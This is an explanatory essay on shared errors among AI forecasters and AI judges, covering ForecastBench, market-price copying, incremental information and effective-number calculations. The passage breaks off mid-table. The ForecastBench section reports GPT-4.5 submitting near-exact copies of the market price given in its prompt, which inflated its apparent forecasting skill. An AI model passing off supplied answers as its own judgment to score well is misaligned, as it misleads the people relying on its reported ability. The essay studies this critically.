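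To see how large this effect can be, suppose each forecast equals the true chance plus independent noise with a standard deviation of *s*. If the true chance is *q* on every question, the outcome has a variance of *q*(1 − *q*), which enters both forecasters' errors. The correlation between their errors is

*q*(1 − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *q*) + *s*²).

If the true chance is 50% and the noise is 0.2, two independent forecasters would have an error correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, which is higher than that of the three AI models.

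Many of the Metaculus questions were more predictable than a coin toss, so the effect there must have been smaller. Spiro doesn't calculate it, but the published scores allow a rough estimate. The Metaculus crowd's Brier score of 0.084 on these questions reflects both its mistakes and unpredictable outcomes, so the average variance from outcomes was probably no more than 0.084. Subtracting the square of each model's average bias from its Brier score gives an error variance of about 0.16. Shared outcomes could therefore account for a correlation of up to about 0.084/0.16, or roughly 0.5, out of the observed 0.77.

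If outcomes contributed the full 0.084, subtracting it from both the shared and the total variance leaves a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' misjudgments of the true chances. If outcomes contributed less, the correlation would be higher, up to 0.77. By this estimate, the models' judgments were far from independent, but the published figure probably overstates their similarity.

The estimate depends on what the crowd and the models knew. The crowd could follow the news while a question was open, but the models saw only the question and some background, so some of the remaining correlation may come from news that none of the models had. Some models may also have learned outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27% of questions as likely leaks because all three models were confident and right. Without those questions, the correlation was 0.78, and shared outcomes could account for 0.4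 to 0.5 of it.

All three models gave "yes" too high a probability, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. The correlation doesn't reflect this shared bias, because an error of the same size on every question doesn't change a correlation.

Spiro also compares the 0.77 with error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found between human forecasters. A fair comparison would use individual Metaculus forecasters on the same 568 questions, because their errors would be measured against the same outcomes. The job applicant ratings that Kim and colleagues collected have a similar problem. Each model's error is the difference between its rating and a human's, so any mistake by the human affects every model's error.

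### Influence on human forecasters

Spiro also tested whether AI forecasts had influenced the Metaculus crowd, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the following months, the crowd's forecasts tended to move towards those of the AI models, with a correlation of 0.20. But the crowd and the models could both have been moving towards the truth. After allowing for movement towards the eventual outcome, Spiro estimated that the crowd moved 0.23 percentage points for every ten points that separated it from the models. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.27 to 0.73, which is consistent with no influence.

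The result was also consistent with some influence, since the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The test compared forecasts from just before the launch with those from about two months after it, and the AI forecasts came from models that didn't exist at the time. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, so they may have less reason than most people to follow an AI model.

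Another comparison suggests that some of the influence ran from people to the models. Before ChatGPT, the crowd and the models overestimated probabilities on largely the same subjects, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. Afterwards, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro suggests that the models learned existing human biases from their training data. Five subjects are too few to establish this, and a permutation test found no significant change between the periods. Shared outcomes may also have inflated the earlier correlation, since 199 of the 259 questions came from that period. For example, if unusually few of the predicted technologies had arrived, both the crowd and the models would have appeared too optimistic about technology.

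### What might make models err alike

Spiro lists three possible causes of shared errors: overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback, and the transformer architecture that most large language models use. Goel and colleagues found that the link between capability and similarity was stronger in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, which fits the fine-tuning explanation. Their preliminary analysis also suggested that a different architecture might not be enough to make models err differently. None of these studies trained otherwise identical models on different data or with different methods, so they can't separate the causes.

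Greater capability may make models more alike, though the evidence is mixed. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 invented trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the share's price and its true value, and found that the rest was more strongly correlated between more capable models. Having the same developer made no significant difference. But Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, perhaps because they avoided simple errors that weaker models shared. For instance, 254 programs failed one problem by running too slowly. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models wrote none.

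Agreement between models can be useful when their information is good. Ross and colleagues simulated markets in which AI traders competed with others who traded at random. Prices stayed closer to the true value as the share of AI traders grew. The researchers then used the same commentary to tell every AI trader, falsely, that the value signal was 25% to 30% too high. In markets with only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its baseline. Each market used a single AI model, so the study didn't test whether a mixture of models would do better when misled.

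### A defence of monoculture

Shared errors don't necessarily make a system of decisions worse. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines the extreme case in which every decision-maker uses the same algorithm, with hiring as the main example. Critics worry that someone the algorithm ranks poorly will be shut out everywhere.

A simulation by Kim and colleagues seems to support this worry. Each simulated firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its AI model ranked highest. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been independent, only about 0.3% would have got none.

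Hedden and Raghavan argue that getting a job matters much more than getting an interview, and that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how many algorithms firms use. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one either way. Someone rejected by one firm may be the next firm's first choice, because the top candidates have already taken jobs. Several algorithms may leave out different people than one shared algorithm would, but without further information about their biases, neither arrangement is more likely to exclude a particular group.

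This defence doesn't apply to forecasting, where the number of correct answers isn't fixed, so everyone who relies on the same wrong forecast is wrong. Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the related objection that a single algorithm loses the benefit of combining different views. They accept that several algorithms do better in this respect if the shared one is no better than each of them.

They reply that everyone could share an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines all the others. They say it could do at least as well as the separate algorithms, and often better, but are unsure whether it would be practical to build. For forecasters, an ensemble's advantage over the best single model would depend on how much the models' errors differ.

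## How much of an AI forecaster's score is its own?

An AI model can make the same mistakes as a prediction market because it has seen the market's price. ForecastBench, a public test of AI and human forecasters, supplies that price to entrants in its main tournament. The entrants' scores therefore reflect the market's forecast as well as their own, and most entrants would have scored at least as well by submitting the price unchanged.

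### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, releases 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated data such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict. One example is whether a measure of expected inflation will have risen by a certain date. The other half are market questions, taken from the prediction markets Manifold and Polymarket and the forecasting sites Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One of these is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. "Market price" here includes the crowd forecasts on the two forecasting sites.

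ForecastBench records each market price when it compiles the questions, ten days before forecasts are due. The delay leaves time to survey people on the same questions (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Tournament entrants receive the price and may also search the web, combine several models or use any other method. A separate baseline leaderboard tests models without the price or any tools.

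The first human survey, in July 2024, included 39 superforecasters, people with consistently strong records in forecasting tournaments. They easily beat the AI models of the time, and the best of those models had all been given the market price. On market questions, the most accurate model overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a Brier score of 0.107 with the price and 0.133 without it. Alur and colleagues reported a score of 0.096 for the price alone.

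Signs of copying became clearer in 2025. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 led all AI models on market questions, including several newer ones. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt.

GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. This is stronger evidence of copying than the correlation, because a model that moved every price halfway towards 50% would have a correlation of 1 with the prices while almost never repeating one. Bastani and colleagues concluded that GPT-4.5 was copying. They also noted that a model that was better at copying would have looked up the current price instead of using one that was ten days old.

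Copying the market price also hid how quickly the models were improving. On market questions, the best models' Brier scores improved by 0.015 a year when they were given the price and by 0.036 a year when they weren't.

### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

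If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a lead as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were 14% to 16%. These results don't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, but the Forecasting Research Institute described them as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

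The institute also warned that its human forecasts dated from 2024. Current AI systems have answered different questions, so it has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. A forecaster who scores 0.08 where the market scores 0.10 gets the same credit as one who scores 0.04 where the market scores 0.06. This adjustment is fair only if beating the market by 0.02 is equally hard on both sets of questions.

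Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the finding a week later in *Not So Fast*. It objected to comparing constantly improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from two years earlier. It also said that the superforecasters worked largely alone, whereas they normally discuss questions and update their forecasts. The second objection is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues report that participants could see and discuss each other's forecasts from about halfway through the nine-day exercise.

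Good Judgment also complained that nobody had examined whether the top systems forecast independently or mostly relied on market prices. It cited GPT-4.5's correlation of 0.994, but that figure is not evidence of how Cassi's newer system works. A Financial Times test of an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions is more relevant. The system did about as well as the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market data.

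According to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on interest-rate decisions. In September 2025, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market's probability was in the low 90s. That difference barely changes the score on a single question, since a 92% forecast gets a Brier score of only 0.0064 when the event happens, where 0 is perfect. With about eight scheduled decisions a year, it would take a long time to show that such a lead wasn't luck.

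The institute announced a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. In November, the blogger Scott Alexander spoke to people at the institute about AI forecasting. He wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and he still cited the July result.

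Metaculus has more recent human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Good Judgment's complaint about outdated human forecasts therefore doesn't explain away the evidence for parity. However, these results don't show how much the AI systems relied on other people's forecasts.

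### What copying the price would score

An analyst writing as Dominus calculated what an entrant would score by adding nothing to the price. Since March 2026, ForecastBench has reported results on a scale called the Brier Index. As Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains, always answering 50% scores 50 on this scale and perfect foresight scores 100. According to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, the formula for market questions is

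index = 100 × (1 − √(*B* − *M* + *C*)),

where *B* is the forecaster's Brier score, *M* is the market's score on the same questions and *C* is the market's average score over all market questions. On 11 August 2026, *C* was 0.0769. ForecastBench calculates *M* from the price on the day forecasts are due, so someone who submitted that price would have *B* equal to *M* and an index of 72.3.

Entrants see a price that is ten days older, and its Brier score is 0.0076 worse on average. Submitting it unchanged would therefore score 100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)), or 70.93. The table shows how others compare on market questions:

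| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| Baseline models without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| The price that entrants see, unchanged | 70.9 |
| The price on the day forecasts are due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline figures come from models that ForecastBench ran twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without it. Seeing the price improved the index in 29 of 30 runs, by a median of 15.7 points. The models did little better than always answering 50% when they couldn't see the price, and they still scored below the price when they could, so their changes to the price made it less accurate on average.

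Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored at or below 70.93. That comparison doesn't allow for luck, so Dominus also tested whether each of 527 entries differed significantly from the market. About 90 were not clearly worse than the market, and even if none of them had any real advantage, two would probably pass a single test by chance.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median were the only two that passed. After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

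Dominus argues that the two that passed deserve more credit than this correction gives them, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The argument is good in the case of the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench has used as its human standard since 2024. It is weaker for Cassi's system, because the institute singled it out for its high score on many of the same questions.

The figure of 442 may also make the entrants look worse than they were. Dominus describes these entries as worse than the price the entrants saw, but the tests use the newer price from the day forecasts were due. An exact copy of the older price would be expected to score worse than the newer one, so some of the 442 may have matched or beaten the price the entrants saw.

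Scores from different dates aren't comparable either. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed since 2024. The market's average Brier score worsened from about 0.056 to 0.077 as more questions resolved, which lowered everyone's index.

### Resemblance to the price

Some of the leading entries stayed very close to the market price. In one anonymous entry among the top 30, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of it. Dominus warns that this closeness doesn't prove copying from the prompt, because entrants from outside the institute don't publish their prompts, and a system with web access might have looked up a newer price.

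The AI forecaster might also have reached the same number by itself. On half of the market questions, the price was within five points of 0% or 100%. Well-informed forecasters will often agree closely on such questions without copying.

The superforecasters also had the market price, and some used it. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." So neither their index of 75.6 nor Cassi's 76.6 measures unaided judgment. The superforecasters' lead of 4.7 points over the copied price is closer to what they added, but some of it may come from ten days of news that came out after that price. Their lead over the newer price is 3.3 points.

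### How a worse forecaster can improve on the price

A forecaster who scores worse than the market can still be useful to someone who already knows the price. Suppose a market gives every event a 50% chance, and an AI model is always certain but right only 65% of the time. The market's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25 and the model's is 0.35. A forecast that gives 70% of the weight to the market and 30% to the model puts a 65% chance on the model's answer. It scores 0.2275, better than either.

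Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out when this happens. The model's disagreements with the price must tend to point in the direction of the price's errors. If *D* is the average squared difference between the model's forecast and the price, and *w* is the best weight for the model, then combining them lowers the price's Brier score by

*w*²*D*.

In the example, *D* is 0.25 and *w* is 0.3, so the gain is 0.0225. If a model copies the price, *D* is zero and so is the gain.

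Alur and colleagues combined their news-searching AI system's forecasts with those of a busy prediction market on 1,610 of the market's questions. The system alone scored 0.126 and the market alone scored 0.111. The best combination gave the system 33% of the weight, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 47%, and scored 0.106.

A weight of one third produces a gain of only a ninth of *D*, because the formula squares the weight. The published scores imply that the system typically differed from the price by about 21 percentage points, which makes *D* about 0.045. A ninth of that is 0.005, which matches the observed gain and is about 4% of the market's score. The 1,610 questions covered only 322 events, each on five different dates, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 independent questions would.

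On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the same method gave the system 87% of the weight. But the system's score on those questions matches the score of the version that had seen the market price, so the 87% probably includes credit for information that came from the market.

### A study that found almost nothing

Vaticinus Research (2026), a developer of forecasting systems, reached a much less favourable conclusion about AI models in its preprint *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*. It analysed 370,972 forecasts from 25 rounds of ForecastBench to measure incremental information, which is what a forecast adds to prediction once the market price is known. Subtracting the market's score from each model's score doesn't measure this, because it leaves the models' ranking unchanged.

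They instead fitted two formulas to the outcomes. One predicts each outcome from the price alone, and the other uses both the price and the model's forecast. The incremental information is

(1/*N*) Σ log(*rᵢ*/*qᵢ*),

where *N* is the number of questions, *qᵢ* is the probability that the first formula gives to what actually happened on question *i*, and *rᵢ* is the probability that the second gives to it. The unit is the nat. A gain of 0.1 nats means that the forecast typically raises the probability of the actual outcome by about a tenth, for example from 60% to 66%.

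The second formula will fit past outcomes slightly better even if the added forecast is useless, because it can fit some of the noise. The expected gain from noise is 1/(2*N*) nats (0.01 for 50 questions). Subtracting it reduced the average gain for AI models from 0.0046 nats to 0.0012 nats. A gain of 0.0012 nats would move a probability of 60% to 60.07%. Models from 2026 added no more than those from 2024.

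Superforecasters added an average of 0.091 nats, about 75 times as much. That ratio is very uncertain because it rests on 23 people and 56 questions from one round. When people and models were scored on the same 56 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.004 to 0.177 nats.

The superforecasters may also have had newer information than the market price reflected. The preprint gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 on its 56 questions, while Dominus gives it 0.100 on 57 questions from the same round, using the price on the day forecasts were due. The preprint therefore probably used an older price. Superforecasters could follow the news in the days after that price was recorded, but many of the AI models couldn't.

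### Why the estimates differ

Tiwari and colleagues found that AI models can improve existing forecasts even without search tools. They tested four open models on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical method, and corrected those forecasts for predictable bias. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the corrected forecasts. But combining all four models with these forecasts improved the score by 3.35%, from 0.0757 to 0.0732.

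A common unit makes the three studies easier to compare. If market prices are well calibrated, a small improvement in Brier score is worth roughly that improvement divided by twice the market's own score, in nats. The last column below uses this approximation, except for the preprint's own figure:

| Study | AI forecasts | Improvement in Brier score | Approximate gain in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaticinus Research | Hundreds of model setups, averaged | – | 0.001 |
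| Alur and colleagues | One system with news search | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Tiwari and colleagues, all questions | Four models without search | 0.0025 | 0.02 |
| Tiwari and colleagues, Polymarket only | The same four models | 0.0004 | 0.003 |

The questions explain part of the difference. On Polymarket, Tiwari and colleagues found a gain close to the preprint's, though the true gain could have been zero. Gains were about ten times as large on Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's platform. When the researchers sorted market and crowd questions by the number of participants or the amount of trading, the AI models received 20% of the weight in the lowest quarter and 3% in the highest. Models probably have less to add when a price already reflects many people's information.

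This can't explain the result of Alur and colleagues, who left out markets with little trading. Their system had the advantage of searching for news, whereas a model without search has no information about events after its training, so it can rarely add anything to a busy market's forecast. Vaticinus Research found weak support for this explanation. Systems from outside teams, several of which could search the web, added 0.004 nats on average, but the gain disappeared without their single best round.

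The methods also differ. The preprint averages over many individual models, including some from 2023, while the other two studies combine several forecasts before measuring what they add. A few models could add something even if the average is near zero. The most informative model in the preprint added 0.013 nats, although the preprint cautions that estimates for individual models are unreliable.

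Alur and colleagues also compared their combination with the raw market price. If prices in that market were predictably too close to 50%, mixing in more extreme forecasts would improve accuracy even without adding new information. The other two studies corrected the price for such biases first.

None of the positive results is secure yet. When Tiwari and colleagues repeated their test on 1,173 later questions, the improvement was 0.0023, almost as large as before, but the confidence interval included zero.

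### What happens when a model sees other forecasts first

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) gave AI models the median forecast of a human crowd. The models became more accurate, but simply averaging the human and AI forecasts worked better. These models are now old, and Karger and colleagues note that the forecasting tournament behind the study had few questions.

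Tiwari and colleagues found a similar effect with newer models and many more questions. They asked for each forecast twice, once without the existing forecast and once with it:

| | Without the existing forecast | With it |
|---|---|---|
| AI models' Brier score | 0.102 | 0.098 |
| Correlation with the existing forecast | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Improvement available from combining the two | 0.0015 | 0.0007 |

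Seeing the existing forecast made the models more accurate but cut what they could add to it by half. A leaderboard would show only the improvement in accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with imitation but doesn't prove that imitation caused the whole drop.

The preprint reports no such loss on ForecastBench, where models added 0.0008 nats without the price and 0.0028 with it, before the correction for noise. The models may have had almost no information of their own to lose, according to the preprint.

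### Leaked answers

Researchers often test AI forecasters on past events, called backtesting, so they don't have to wait for outcomes. The forecaster must have no access to anything published after the forecast date, which is hard to guarantee when it uses search tools. Alur and colleagues give the example of a model asked to predict, as of July 2024, whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December. A search for "Google stock price analysis" might return an article that reveals the answer, even if the tool is supposed to exclude later articles.

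A leak looks exactly like incremental information, since the forecaster learns something that the market price didn't reflect. If a forecaster copies a market price that scores 0.111 but finds leaked answers to 5% of the questions, its score improves to about 0.105, slightly better than the combined forecast of Alur and colleagues.

They estimated that 1.65% of their search results contained later information. Removing every suspicious response on ForecastBench changed their system's Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. This is reassuring, but they don't report the same check for the busier market, where the system earned a third of the weight. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent analyses, treats backtests as unreliable evidence that AI systems match superforecasters, partly because many of the studies report problems with leaks.

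Forecasts of events that haven't happened yet avoid the problem. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran their system on open markets without giving it access to prices. On the 64 markets that closed within days, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, while the market scored 0.111 (lower is better). Search clearly helped, but 64 markets were too few to show whether the system was better than the market.

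## How many independent opinions is a dependent group worth?

A group of forecasters can be worth far fewer independent opinions than it has members. If ten forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.6, the group's average is only as accurate as the average of about 1.6 independent forecasters. This figure is called the group's effective number, and adding more forecasters of the same kind can never raise it above 1.7. Majority votes have a similar limit, but it needs a separate calculation.

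### From error correlation to effective number

Suppose *n* forecasters estimate the same quantity. Each one's error averages zero and has a variance (average squared error) of σ², and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the sum of their errors is then *n*σ² plus *r*σ² for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. Averaging divides the sum by *n*, which divides its variance by *n*², so the average forecast has an error variance of

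σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent forecasters has an error variance of σ²/*m*. The two are equal when *m* is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

which is the effective number. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.6, it is 10/6.4, or about 1.6. As the group grows, it approaches 1/*r*, or about 1.7.

| Error correlation | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Upper limit |
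|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The limit exists because averaging reduces only the part of the error that forecasters don't share. Suppose ten people guess the number of sweets in a jar, and each guess has an error variance of 100. If the correlation between their errors is 0.6, 60 of that variance comes from something that misleads everyone, such as the shape of the jar, and 40 comes from each person's own mistakes. Averaging the ten guesses cuts the 40 to 4 but leaves the 60, for a total of 64. Averaging a thousand such guesses would still leave just over 60, while averaging ten independent guesses would cut the total to 10.

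*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on that number tend to be "remarkably low". Survey statisticians use the same formula for this equivalence when they sample people in clusters, such as neighbours, whose answers tend to be alike.

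If some pairs of forecasters are more alike than others, the formula still works for a simple average with *r* as the mean correlation, provided that everyone is equally accurate. But it doesn't account for any bias that all the forecasters share, which averaging would not correct. For example, Spiro's three AI models all tend to give "yes" too high a probability.

Those three models are worth 1.2 independent ones at Spiro's published error correlation of 0.77, and 1.5 at the lower estimate of about 0.5, which allows for shared outcomes.

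### How disagreement improves an average

Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, found an exact relation between disagreement and accuracy that holds on every single question. Let *y* be the outcome (1 or 0), *pᵢ* the forecast of member *i* and *p̄* the group's average forecast. Each member's error has two parts:

*pᵢ* − *y* = (*pᵢ* − *p̄*) + (*p̄* − *y*).

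Squaring both sides gives

(*pᵢ* − *y*)² = (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)² + (*p̄* − *y*)² + 2(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)(*p̄* − *y*).

Now average this over the members. The last term disappears, because the members' distances above and below their own average cancel out. Rearranging the rest gives

(*p̄* − *y*)² = average of (*pᵢ* − *y*)² − average of (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)².

The squared error of the average forecast therefore equals the members' average squared error minus their spread. For example, two forecasters give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. Their average forecast is 0.75, with a squared error of 0.0625. The difference of 0.0225 is their spread, since each forecast is 0.15 from the average and 0.15² is 0.0225. If the event hadn't happened, all the errors would have been larger, but the difference would still have been 0.0225.

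An average forecast therefore always scores at least as well as its members do on average. It can still score worse than the best member, as it does here, where the forecast of 0.9 had a squared error of 0.01.

Spread doesn't help if it comes from bad forecasts. Suppose the first forecaster had said 0.1 instead of 0.6. The spread would rise from 0.0225 to 0.16, but the members' average squared error would rise by more, from 0.085 to 0.41. The average forecast would be 0.5, and its squared error would be 0.25, four times as large as before.

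Krogh and Vedelsby saw this trade-off when they trained five small neural networks to reproduce a simple curve from 200 examples. Withholding different examples from each network made the networks disagree more, but left each with less to learn from. In the experiment they report in detail, the group's error was the same whether they withheld 40 examples from each network or none. In other experiments, withholding examples sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

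The variance formula shows how much accuracy is worth giving up for a different view. If two forecasters' errors are independent, an equally weighted average of their forecasts beats the first forecaster alone as long as the second's error variance is less than three times the first's. That limit falls to about 1.5 times when the correlation between their errors is 0.6, and to about 1.1 times when it is 0.9. Weights that take account of accuracy and correlation can do better than equal weights.

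### The forecaster who is hardest to replace

Because spread matters, a forecaster's own score is a poor guide to what they would add to a group. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five AI models on 113 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament. Four were general models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5). The researchers, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, had trained the fifth, a smaller open model, to forecast.

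They tried all 101 possible teams of five forecasts with at most three from the same model. The best team had two forecasts from the trained model, one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and none from Kimi. They then excluded each of those four models in turn and looked for the best team without it. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, excluding Grok lowered the best score by about 1.7 points, excluding the trained model lowered it by 0.6, and excluding either Gemini or GPT-5 lowered it by less than 0.1.

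Grok was the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other general models. Gemini and GPT-5 were each easy to replace because either could largely stand in for the other, but a team might still need one of them. If a team had two exact copies of an excellent forecaster, removing one would not reduce its accuracy, but removing both could reduce it a lot.

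The exact figures are uncertain. Aitchison and colleagues used one tournament, gave no confidence intervals, and chose the best teams using the same questions they scored them on. Much of a 1.7-point difference on 113 questions could be luck.

### The limit on a majority vote

People usually combine yes/no answers by voting instead of averaging. The classic argument for voting is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time, and their votes are independent given the truth, the majority in a large enough group is almost certain to be right. If nine such voters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time.

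Shared noise prevents this. Imagine that each voter forms an impression of the question and votes correctly if its strength, *S*, is above zero:

*S* = *m* + √*ρ* *U* + √(1 − *ρ*) *V*.

Here *m* sets how accurate the voters are. *U* is random noise, such as a misleading news report, that affects everyone who faces that question, and *V* is the voter's own noise. Both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The latent correlation, *ρ*, is the correlation between two voters' impressions.

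In a very large group, the voters' own noise cancels out, so the majority is wrong whenever *m* + √*ρ* *U* is below zero. The chance of this is

Φ(−*m*/√*ρ*),

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a number drawn from the bell curve is below *x*. Voters who are right 80% of the time have an *m* of 0.84. If the latent correlation is 0.5, the majority is still wrong about 12% of the time, however many people vote. The figure is 3% with a latent correlation of 0.2 and 17% with one of 0.8.

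Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved that in this model even the best rule for combining the votes can't get below this floor. They also asked 12 AI models whether proposed answers to medical exam questions were correct, and estimated an average latent correlation of 0.55. The best five-model team that their selection method found was wrong 16.3% of the time. In one typical run, the most accurate model was wrong 16.9% of the time on its own.

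The latent correlation differs from the correlation an observer would calculate directly from right and wrong answers. In the 80% example, two voters with a latent correlation of 0.5 are both wrong on 8.7% of questions, which is an error correlation of about 0.3. Putting 0.3 into the formula by mistake would give an error floor of 6% instead of 12%.

### Jurors who share all their evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, find a similar limit in a different way. In most trials, the jurors see only what the court shows them. An innocent person's hair, blown to the crime scene by the wind, may mislead all of them, however many there are. Because each juror can misread the evidence in their own way, their votes may be independent given the evidence, though not given the truth.

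Dietrich and List assume that each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal observer would. They prove that, as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. Suppose the evidence points the right way in 90% of cases and each juror reads it correctly 80% of the time. A single juror is then right 74% of the time, a majority of nine is right about 88% of the time, and no jury, however large, can do better than 90%.

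The limit holds even for a unanimous verdict. If guilt and innocence were equally likely before the trial, a unanimous guilty vote could raise the probability of guilt to no more than 90%. A court that required 95% certainty could not convict, even with the ten million jurors in Dietrich and List's example.

Forecasters who share a source face the same limit, as the friends who relied on one weather report did.

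### What groups of AI models are worth

Several recent studies have calculated effective numbers for AI models, mostly when the models act as judges of other systems' answers:

| Group | Error correlation | Effective number | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges built from five open models (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Nine models from seven developers (Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
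| Five models classifying software (*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026)) | 0.52 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Asking one model the same question repeatedly usually adds even less. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same model were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ones on one benchmark. Twenty would have been worth at most 1.9.

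Kohli tested the nine models on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong answer. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But Kohli found a similar effective number, 2.0, on a benchmark for choosing the better of two responses.

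Counting dependent votes as separate observations makes results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of responses, had ten judges vote on each pair, and tested whether one type of response was significantly better. In one subject area, they got a significant result in 79% of the draws when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as a single observation.

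A higher effective number doesn't make a group more accurate than another group, because it compares the group only with independent judges as good as its own members. Hossain and colleagues compared three groups on the same 400 pairs:

| Group | Average accuracy of members | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges built from five open models | 63% | 3.75 | 60% |
| Three leading models | 92% | 1.41 | 93.3% |
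| Six leading models and five open ones | 78% | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three leading models shared the most errors but had the most accurate majority vote. They beat the mixed group by only seven pairs, though, and on 300 pairs from a safety dataset the mixed group was more accurate, at 71.3% to 68.0%.

### What the correlation between pairs leaves out

Even two groups with equally accurate members and the same error correlations can vote very differently. Imagine two groups of three forecasters who each answer 100 yes/no questions. In both groups, every forecaster gets 20 questions wrong and every pair is wrong together on 10, so each pair has an error correlation of 0.375. Both groups have an effective number of about 1.7. But their mistakes could fall like this:

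| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrong | 60 questions | 70 questions |
| One wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Two wrong | 0 | 30 |
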